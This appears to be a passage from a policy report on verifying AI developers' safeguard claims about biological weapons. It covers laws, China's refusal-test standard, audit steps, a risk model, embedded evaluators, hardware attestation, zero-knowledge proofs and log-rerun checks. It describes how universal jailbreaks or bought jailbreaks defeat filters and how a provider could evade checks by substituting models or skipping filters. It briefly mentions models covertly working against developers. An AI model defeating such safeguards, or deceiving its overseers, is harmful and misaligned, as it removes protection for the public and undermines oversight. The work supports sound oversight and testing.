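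The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about these risks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The company's claim about biological weapons could be illegal if false, unless made reasonably and in good faith. But SB 53 gives the state no right to test the model, so the state would need another way to find out that the claim was false. Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers, and the attorney general's best source may be an engineer who knows that one app runs without the biology filter.

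New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. Companies will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The maximum penalty will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### Federal tests in the United States

The federal government tests more models than either state but has less formal power over the results. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced on 5 May 2026 that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let CAISI test their models before and after release. The 2024 partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI continue on updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some on unreleased models.

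Developers often give CAISI models with reduced or no safeguards so that its staff can measure a model's knowledge of biological weapons, which refusals would hide. These tests show how much damage a failed safeguard could do. To find out whether safeguards fail, CAISI also has to attack the product customers use. The American and British governments' joint evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) covered biological capabilities and the effectiveness of safeguards separately.

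If CAISI finds a weakness, the company decides whether to improve the product. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, so outsiders may never see the results. CAISI's parent department did force Fable 5 offline, but it used export controls to do so.

An executive order of 2 June 2026 gave officials until 1 August to draw up a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models. They met the deadline, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the White House would not say whether it planned to publish the document. As long as the framework remains secret, a company that officials have not briefed might have to decide whether to take part without knowing the terms, and outsiders can't check whether a review followed it.

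Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have also pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. How well those auditors can check the claim about biological weapons depends largely on what a company lets them see.

### China's tests before release

China requires companies to test many public AI services before launch and file the results with the Cyberspace Administration. The current national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. It applies these minimum numbers:

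| Test | Questions the company must prepare | Questions it must draw | Passing result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers | 2,000, covering 31 risks | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500, covering 17 of those risks | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The company writes the test questions and can run the tests itself or hire someone else to run them. It submits a safety assessment to the provincial branch of the Cyberspace Administration, which can try out the service before deciding whether to accept the filing. The limit on wrongful refusals is a strength, because a company can't pass by blocking every difficult question. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act sets such a limit.

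The tests reveal little about biological weapons, however. The 31 risks include subversion, terrorism, discrimination and violations of privacy, but none is specific to biological weapons. A model can also pass while failing completely in one category. The standard requires a company's list of questions to refuse to include only 20 on each risk. If a model answers all 20 questions on one risk and refuses the other 480, its refusal rate is 96%. In a random draw of 300 questions, it would pass about 95% of the time. A regulator could prevent this by setting a minimum refusal rate for each category and keeping its own questions secret.

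### How an audit runs

An audit of the claim about biological weapons has to make it precise enough to fail. There is no standard procedure yet, but the arrangements that companies and evaluators have published suggest six steps:

1. **Scope.** The auditor and the company list every product, model version and filter that the claim covers, including apps built by other businesses and versions for vetted scientists. They also agree on what would count as a failure.
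2. **The unprotected model.** The auditor puts harmful biology questions to a copy without safeguards. If it can't answer them, the protected product's refusals prove little. If it can, its answers show how much help a successful attacker would get.
3. **Code and logs.** The auditor checks that the filter in the test is the one customers have, and looks for periods or products in which it was off.
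4. **The auditor's own attacks.** Skilled people and software attack the ordinary product with questions the company has not seen.
5. **Right of reply.** The company reads a draft, corrects errors and asks for the removal of details that would help attackers or competitors.
6. **Publication.** The auditor publishes the findings and says what the company withheld or removed.

Auditors can use the logs to check whether the filter ran on all of the real traffic, which they can't learn from test attacks. Suppose an auditor draws 300 requests at random from a month's traffic and finds that the filter checked all of them. By the rule of three, the filter probably missed less than 1% of the traffic. But a six-hour outage in a 30-day month would leave about 0.8% of requests unchecked, and a sample of 300 would miss it about 8% of the time. The auditor should therefore also search the complete record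 for gaps. Both checks assume that the company's logs are genuine.

Auditors can also ask for documents that the company wrote for itself. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, prepared its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic provided five passages that it had removed from its public risk report, a draft of its internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark every conclusion that relied on evidence the public couldn't see. In an earlier case, Anthropic supplied both the complete and the redacted drafts, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A reviewer with both versions can judge whether the cuts would mislead readers.

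A company that is allowed to comment on a draft audit could use that right to rewrite the findings, so the auditor should disclose what changed in response. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes do this in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), reporting that Anthropic's comments led to minor changes in wording and method but changed none of the conclusions.

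### From test results to an estimate of risk

An audit may find that experts need 500 hours to get past the biology filter. Whether that is long enough depends on how many people would try, how long they would persist and how much the model would help them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could estimate this. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In the paper's example, an imaginary company worried about novices with less than $30,000 to spend argues that the harm its AI assistant adds, on average, stays below a threshold chosen in advance.

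The company has experts write a set of requests that represent the steps in making a weapon. Red-teamers try to get the safeguarded model to answer them, and graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's). The scores give a curve for each red-teamer, showing requests fulfilled against time spent.

The company tells red-teamers when it would have banned them but lets them keep their accounts, so that bans don't keep interrupting the test. For each of these bans, it adds the time an abuser would need to get a new account, as measured by a second team, to the time the red-teamer spent working. If someone works for five days and triggers three bans, and a new account takes two days to get, the time plotted on the curve is 5 + 3 × 2 = 11 days.

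The company then estimates the yearly risk:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here, a is the number of attempts per year and D is the average harm from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how long people persist before giving up, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who persists for time t. The integral is the average chance of success across everyone who tries. The company calculates the risk without its assistant and with the protected assistant, and the difference is the uplift.

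Safeguards enter the calculation as a delay. Suppose a novice would need time r/Q to make r requests of the unprotected model, where Q is the number of requests per day, and the safeguards add time E(r). Then:

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

Safeguards make novices take longer to reach the same chance of success, and many give up before then. In a made-up example, every month of useful work requires two more months of getting past safeguards. Someone who persists for 12 months therefore gets only as far as they would have in four months without safeguards.

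| Time before giving up | Share of people | Success without the assistant | Success with the unprotected model | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 3 months | 40% | 0.1% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 12 months | 10% | 1% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Average | | 0.14% | 1.55% | 0.45% |

If ten people try each year and a success kills 1,000 people on average, the protected assistant adds 10 × 1,000 × (0.45% − 0.14%) = 31 expected deaths a year. The unprotected model would add 141. A company with a threshold of 50 expected deaths a year could release the protected version. But if 20 people try each year, the protected version adds 62 expected deaths, and the company should not release it.

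Nobody knows the number of attempts that precisely. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and many of those inputs are experts' guesses. An auditor can still use the model to see which guess a decision depends on. They can ask for a range for each input, rerun the calculation with the least favourable values and see whether the answer changes.

In this calculation, the time needed to find a jailbreak is also not enough by itself to measure how well safeguards work. Anthropic's red-team results suggested that finding a universal jailbreak for its newest classifiers takes at least about 580 hours on average, or more than 14 full working weeks. Most people in the example would give up sooner. But a novice who buys a jailbreak or finds one online skips that work, and the safeguards then add almost no delay. Clymer and colleagues' imaginary company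 therefore searches social media and black markets for jailbreaks and buys any that a novice could afford.

The method also includes continued testing after release. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards, but the risk takes three months to pass the threshold because each weapons project takes a long time. The company has promised to fix the problem or restrict access within one month, so it acts in time. It might not if someone could cause the harm with a few requests over a few days. The method therefore suits biological weapons better than, for example, an attack on a substation with firearms. It also leaves out states and well-funded groups, so a good result would support a narrower claim than "our safeguards block help with biological weapons".

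### Evaluators inside the companies

Most audits begin when a company hands over a finished model or document. An embedded evaluator works inside the company with nearly the same access as an employee, and can follow decisions as staff make them.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced in September that Accenture, a consulting firm, would attack Anthropic's models, test their safeguards and assess their alignment, or how far they act as their developers intend. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that METR had begun to receive employee-like access and named SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, as an evaluator.

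METR's team of six has company computers, desks and nearly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment staff, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, but it can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). These terms are still better for METR than those of the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, which Anthropic could have vetoed entirely.

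METR took no payment from Anthropic for its latest assessment, only free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). By contrast, Anthropic pays Accenture directly. In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Stanciuc (2026) notes that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding, but neither exists yet.

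METR's main findings so far concern the speed of AI development, not misuse, but they are still a good test of the terms of its access. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative because, it said, the evidence could help competitors. METR was free to state its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

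METR could also disagree with Anthropic in public. Anthropic had judged the risk of catastrophe from its July models to be low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic would have had a reason to remove that finding if it had controlled the review's conclusions.

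Readers can't retrace METR's reasoning, though. A British House of Commons committee asked about the redactions in November. White (2026) replied for the company on 4 December in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refusing to supply the unredacted report and accepting that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee therefore has to rely on METR's judgement too.

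SecureBio's expertise and Accenture's assignment to test safeguards are more relevant to the claim about biological weapons than METR's recent work. An obvious first job for them is at Anthropic, which has paused general releases and, Johnson reported, judged its own misuse classifiers to be below standard. An embedded evaluator could publish the number of attempts, the hours spent and the failure rates before and after the improvements, without describing any attack.

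OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to match Anthropic's employee-level access. In November OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The evaluators receive the internal resources each assessment needs, which may include source code, training data and monitoring systems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. He thinks they may still satisfy the White House Accord, which suggests that the Accord requires little.

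Apollo, which looks for signs that models covertly work against their developers, has published its terms with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Requiring confirmation protects staff from being quoted carelessly, but it also lets OpenAI keep an employee's warning out of the report if Apollo can't establish it independently.

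The first OpenAI assessments cover models in training and internal use, so they won't directly check whether ChatGPT helps the public with biological weapons. In October, METR separately reported on gaps in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents.

### Weaknesses and remedies

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, graded twelve companies' written safety policies against 65 criteria in 2025, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The criteria include whether an outsider verifies that a company's safeguards are strong enough. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve policies would have scored only 52%. The scores measure what companies promise, and a company could do more or less verification in practice.

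#### Independence

Accenture has the clearest conflict of interest. Anthropic pays it, and it is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, so a harsh report could damage both business relationships. METR took no payment for its assessment, but it may still be close to the people it checks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

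Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have also attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people consider AI a grave danger. People could therefore suspect evaluators of being too friendly to a company or too hostile to its products. Publishing evidence helps against both charges because readers can then judge the work itself.

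Gyges's most serious objection is that Anthropic can end the arrangement. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisor, and Anthropic's evaluators have no comparable legal protection. Amodei now wants legislation to cover auditing and embedded evaluators. A law could have a regulator choose the auditor, pay it from a levy on all large developers, and bar it from selling those developers other services. It should also require a public explanation when a company ends an audit early.

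#### Secrecy

The case for secrecy is stronger for misuse than for the speed of research, because a detailed account of a successful attack on a biology filter could help the next attacker. That justifies withholding the attack method, but a company could also use it as an excuse to hide an embarrassing failure rate. Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that others can judge the evaluators too. Cotra is writing about loss of control, where companies' claims are often too vague to test. Claims about filters are easier to make precise, so auditors of safeguards have less excuse for publishing only a verdict. When details must stay secret, a second auditor could read the full report and say whether it supports the published conclusions.

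#### Expertise

Few people can do this work. METR's assessment took two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks to study one question at one company. An audit of biology safeguards also needs people who know both microbiology and how to attack AI models. A shortage could weaken the European code, since a company that can't find a qualified evaluator may go without one. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has pointed to repeatable tests as well as expertise. Software could run such tests on every company's models, which would give specialists more time for new attacks.

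Evaluators also become targets for thieves. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys earlier this year. The key only gave access to public models, but one for an unprotected model would be far more dangerous. A regulator should therefore inspect an auditor's security before granting it access to an unprotected model, and may prefer that the auditor work on the company's own computers.

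#### Changes after the audit

A report describes the product at the time of the test. The company in Clymer and colleagues' example updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours, so it would have changed them more than 70 times during METR's eleven weeks. Most updates would strengthen the filter, but a fix for one false positive might reintroduce a vulnerability that had already been fixed.

One remedy is to keep a secret set of attacks and run it automatically after every update. If an update raised the share of attacks that succeed from 1% to 3%, a set of 100 attacks would have about a 5% chance of showing no successes, but a set of 1,000 would almost certainly show the change. Skilled people could then repeat the full test after a major release or when the automatic results worsen. Audit reports should also have an expiry date.

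The table shows who can currently check the claim about biological weapons.

| Who | What they can see | When | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| European AI Office | The company's report on the model; on request, documents, the model and its source code | Normally by release, and later if it investigates | Can demand stronger safeguards or withdrawal; the Commission can impose fines |
| CAISI | The model, often without safeguards | Before and after release, if the company agrees | None under the agreements; improvements are voluntary |
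| California | The published framework and risk summary, incident reports and employees' warnings | At release, and after an incident | Attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation |
| New York | Similar documents and incident reports | From 1 January 2027 | Penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| China's Cyberspace Administration | The company's test results and the service itself | Before public launch | Can refuse the filing, which blocks a lawful launch |
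| Evaluators embedded at Anthropic | Internal data, systems and staff, to an extent Anthropic agrees with each | During development and after release | Can publish findings, in METR's case subject to redaction, but cannot stop a release |

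## Technical proof that a safeguard is running

An evaluator inside a company can watch its biology filter work, but the next day the company could serve a different model, exempt a large customer from the filter, or send accounts it recognises as testers to a better-protected version. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists other changes that users can't easily notice, such as switching to a smaller model at busy times or changing the model's hidden instructions. Hidden instructions matter for safety. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, handled conversations about self-harm much worse without them.

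Engineers are therefore looking for ways to prove which software produced an answer. Developers also have reason to want such proof, because it would reveal an employee or intruder who tampered with a model.

### Attestation

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner can't read or alter. They can also issue an attestation, a signed statement about which software is running there. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, used attestation to prove that a filter stood in front of an AI agent:

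1. The hardware loads a program containing the filter and computes a hash of it, called the measurement. Changing one line of the program changes the measurement.
2. The program loads the developer's private agent and passes its requests and answers through the filter.
3. The hardware signs a statement containing the measurement and a hash of the request and answer. The developer can't get at the signing key.
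4. The user checks the signature, works out the measurement of the published program and compares the two. Hashing the request and answer as well rules out a statement copied from another conversation.

Jin and colleagues tried altering the filter's code, the statement and the answer, and the check caught all 210 attempts. The filter and agent took 25% to 38% longer than on an ordinary server, and each signature added a tenth of a second. The server cost 19 cents an hour, which most businesses could afford, compared with one cent for an ordinary server.

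Users could compute the measurement themselves because the filter was public. For a secret commercial filter, an auditor could inspect the code and publish the approved measurement, though users would then have to trust the auditor. A company that retrains its filter daily would also need a new approval each day.

Attestation also requires trust in the chip maker, because anyone with its signing keys could sign a false statement. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, NVIDIA excludes "sophisticated Physical attacks" from the guarantees for its H100 chip. This is a serious gap when the company under inspection owns the building where the chips are kept. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, reports that current systems are typically unsuitable for the largest models, whose weights fill several terabytes of memory.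 A separate filter is much smaller, so it may be a better place to start using attestation.

The measured program can have flaws too. If it lets the agent run commands inside the protected area, the agent may bypass the filter. The program can also depend on software running elsewhere. Jin and colleagues' program sent text to an outside service that offered the filter model Llama Guard 3. The attestation showed that the program had requested a check, but users had to trust the service to run the right model.

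The hardest thing to prove is which route requests take, because a company could run a second server without a filter and supply valid attestations only for the first. One remedy is to encrypt the model's weights and release the key only to hardware that attests to running the approved software, including the filter. Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published an early sketch of such a system in June 2025. Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* describes an open format, the Weight Custody Manifest, for stating the conditions for releasing the key. The format's public demonstration uses synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*.

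Locking the weights works well against a customer who never had an unencrypted copy, but the developer has one, so a regulator would also need to know what the company is running on its other chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that data centres keep a register of their chips' work for inspectors to check.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

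A company can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a particular model produced an answer, without relying on trusted hardware. The company publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that ties it to one set of model weights without revealing them. It then supplies a proof that those weights produced each answer. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

The checker avoids repeating the whole calculation by testing it at random. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose a company claims that A × B = C, where each matrix has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Recomputing C in the usual way takes a billion multiplications. The checker can instead pick a random column of numbers, r, and test whether

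A(Br) = Cr

This test takes only three million multiplications. If the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime near two billion, a wrong C passes at most about once in two billion tries. Real systems link many such tests, replace the matrices with commitments, and add random numbers that hide the weights.

Proofs used to be too slow to be practical. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. A model makes one pass for each token, so proving a 2,000-token answer at that speed would take more than 18 days. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) give more recent timings for small models.

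Two systems from late 2026 are much faster. Anthropic introduced FlashProve on 2 November in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), and *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system for open-weight models. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives FlashProve's speed.

| Model | Parameters | Text covered | Proving time | Source |
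|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.8 billion | 16 tokens | 526 seconds on a 32-thread CPU | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | One run of the model | 388 seconds | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds on one GPU | Solberg |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion, about 17 billion active per token | 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds on one GPU, averaged over a batch | Pogorelec |

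*Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for Llama 4 Maverick took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve's average time understates the wait, because it handles 24 requests together and a batch takes nearly four minutes.

Proving every answer would still be very expensive. FlashProve uses 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as answering normally. Its commitment covers about 16 million requests, so a service with 10 million chats a day would need a new one every day and a half. Solberg puts the cost of a Sable proof at 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. At that price, the same service would pay $640,000 a day to prove every answer, but less than $20 to prove 300 randomly chosen ones. However, Sable doesn't hide the weights, and about 20,000 proofs would be enough to reveal a closed model's weights.

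By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the model's top choice after a given text. An optional setting checks every token of an answer, but against a looser rule. If the company cuts an answer short, the proof still passes because FlashProve treats the shortened text as a complete answer. Sable covers the whole answer, including where it stops.

In both systems, the proof covers a modified model that calculates only with whole numbers. Ordinary models round at each step, so their results can depend on the order of the additions. The most likely next token in FlashProve's version of Llama differs from the usual version's at 6.8% of positions in one collection of text and 9.4% in another. For Sable's version of Qwen2.5, the figure is about 14%. The modified model may refuse different requests, so an auditor should run the safety tests on the version that the proof covers.

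Song's system works with the ordinary model because it tolerates small rounding differences and checks random parts of the calculation. At its default settings, a company could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Reducing that share to a tenth makes proving take 6.6 times as much work.

None of these proofs shows that a separate filter checked the answer. Song notes that such a filter needs its own commitment. The company would have to commit to the filter's weights and threshold, then prove that the text the user received scored below that threshold. If the threshold were left out, the company could use a filter that scores text from 0 to 100 but blocks only scores above 100, so it would never block anything. If the filter is a probe, the proof must also show that the internal signals it reads are genuine.

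Software mistakes could undermine a sound mathematical design. Anthropic has published machine-checked proofs of FlashProve's protocol, but Pogorelec reports that the company doesn't promise that the paper, the formal protocol and the running code all match, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

### Rerunning logged requests

If the company keeps good records, an auditor can do a much simpler check by rerunning randomly chosen log entries on the approved software. For each request, the company logs the answer, the versions of the model and filter, the filter's score and the random seed that the model used to choose its words. Every hour it publishes a hash of the log, which prevents it from quietly rewriting entries later.

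Suppose 1% of requests skip the filter. By the rule of three, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. For a share s of skipped requests and k checks, the chance is:

1 − (1 − s)^k

| Requests that skip the filter | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 3% | About 30,000 |

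The last row could describe one exempted customer who sends 1,000 of a service's 10 million daily chats. An auditor who samples each large customer separately would easily find that exemption.

The calculation assumes that a check always reveals a skipped filter, so the log must include the scores. Suppose the log recorded only whether the company allowed each request, and the filter normally flags one request in 1,000. Most requests that skipped the filter would look correct, because the filter would have allowed them anyway. If 1% of requests skipped the filter, the rerun would contradict the log for only 1% × 0.1% of all requests, or one in 100,000, and 300 checks would have about a 0.3% chance of finding one.

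A dishonest company could also leave requests out of the log. An auditor can detect this by sending harmless requests from ordinary accounts and later looking for them in the log. If 1% of all requests are missing, sending 300 test requests gives the auditor the same 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

The company must not be able to predict or influence which parts of the computation are checked. In Song's system, a calculation based on the company's own committed data can determine the sample, so a cheating company could retry in private until it got a sample that would pass. If half the computation were wrong, seven truly random checks would catch it 99% of the time. To allow for 2^64 secret retries, Song uses 105 checks on each of three groups, which keeps the chance of cheating successfully in any one group below one in a trillion (2^64 × 0.5^105 = 2^−41). An auditor who draws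 the sample after the company has fixed its log needs far fewer checks.

A language model is hard to rerun exactly because its results can change with the number of requests a chip processes together, and one different token changes everything after it. The auditor can instead feed the logged answer to the approved model and check at each position whether the logged token was a plausible choice, allowing for rounding. A filter is easier to rerun because it usually gives one score for a piece of text.

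Rerunning requires access to both the model's weights and customers' conversations. Scher and Thiergart suggest doing it in a data centre that all parties trust. It wouldn't be possible for customers whose contracts forbid the company to keep their conversations.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a method in which the company commits to the model's internal values and reveals a few chosen at random. Checking takes about 12 milliseconds, but the guarantee is weaker than that of a full proof, and the company must reveal some of the weights.

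### Testing for a substituted model

Outsiders can also test a service without its owner's help if they have a trusted copy of the audited model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) uses prompts that look like ordinary traffic, so that the company can't recognise the tester. For each prompt, the auditor might generate 99 answers with the trusted copy, add the service's answer, and rank all 100 by a numerical score. If both models are the same, the service's answer is equally likely to land in any position. A cluster near one end across many prompts suggests that the service is running a different or modified model.

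A company can make it harder to detect that it has substituted another model by doing so only some of the time. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that an earlier test did no better than chance when 20% of answers came from the substitute. Differences in the software that runs a model could also produce false results.

The newer *API-TAIL* (2026) adjusts for such legitimate differences and then counts unusually improbable answers. It met its false-alarm standard on all 26 honest services it tested, and it detected 10% substitution with a few hundred requests, which cost cents. It still needs a copy of the model to calculate the probabilities, and outsiders rarely have a copy of a closed model.

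These tests are poor at detecting a missing filter because a filter leaves most ordinary answers unchanged. An auditor could instead save harmless prompts that the approved filter wrongly blocked during the audit. If the service later answers 150 of 200 such prompts, the company has changed the filter or turned it off for that account. The change may be a legitimate improvement, so the auditor would then need to see the new version.

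### Proof that a bad filter ran

In Jin and colleagues' experiments, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe content, and 41% of the items it flagged as unsafe were harmless. The hardware would still sign a valid attestation for every unsafe answer the filter missed. A dishonest developer could also keep testing against the public filter until a harmful answer got through, then show users the attestation. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising the attestation as proof of safety.

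Likewise, if someone jailbreaks an approved model, a zero-knowledge proof will correctly show that the approved model produced the harmful answer. Only attack tests can measure how often jailbreaks succeed, and Scher and Thiergart caution that the science of evaluating models is still at an early stage.

A proof can make those attack tests more useful, though. A hospital could use a working attestation to confirm that its requests pass through the filter that red-teamers attacked, not a later version that nobody outside the company has tested.
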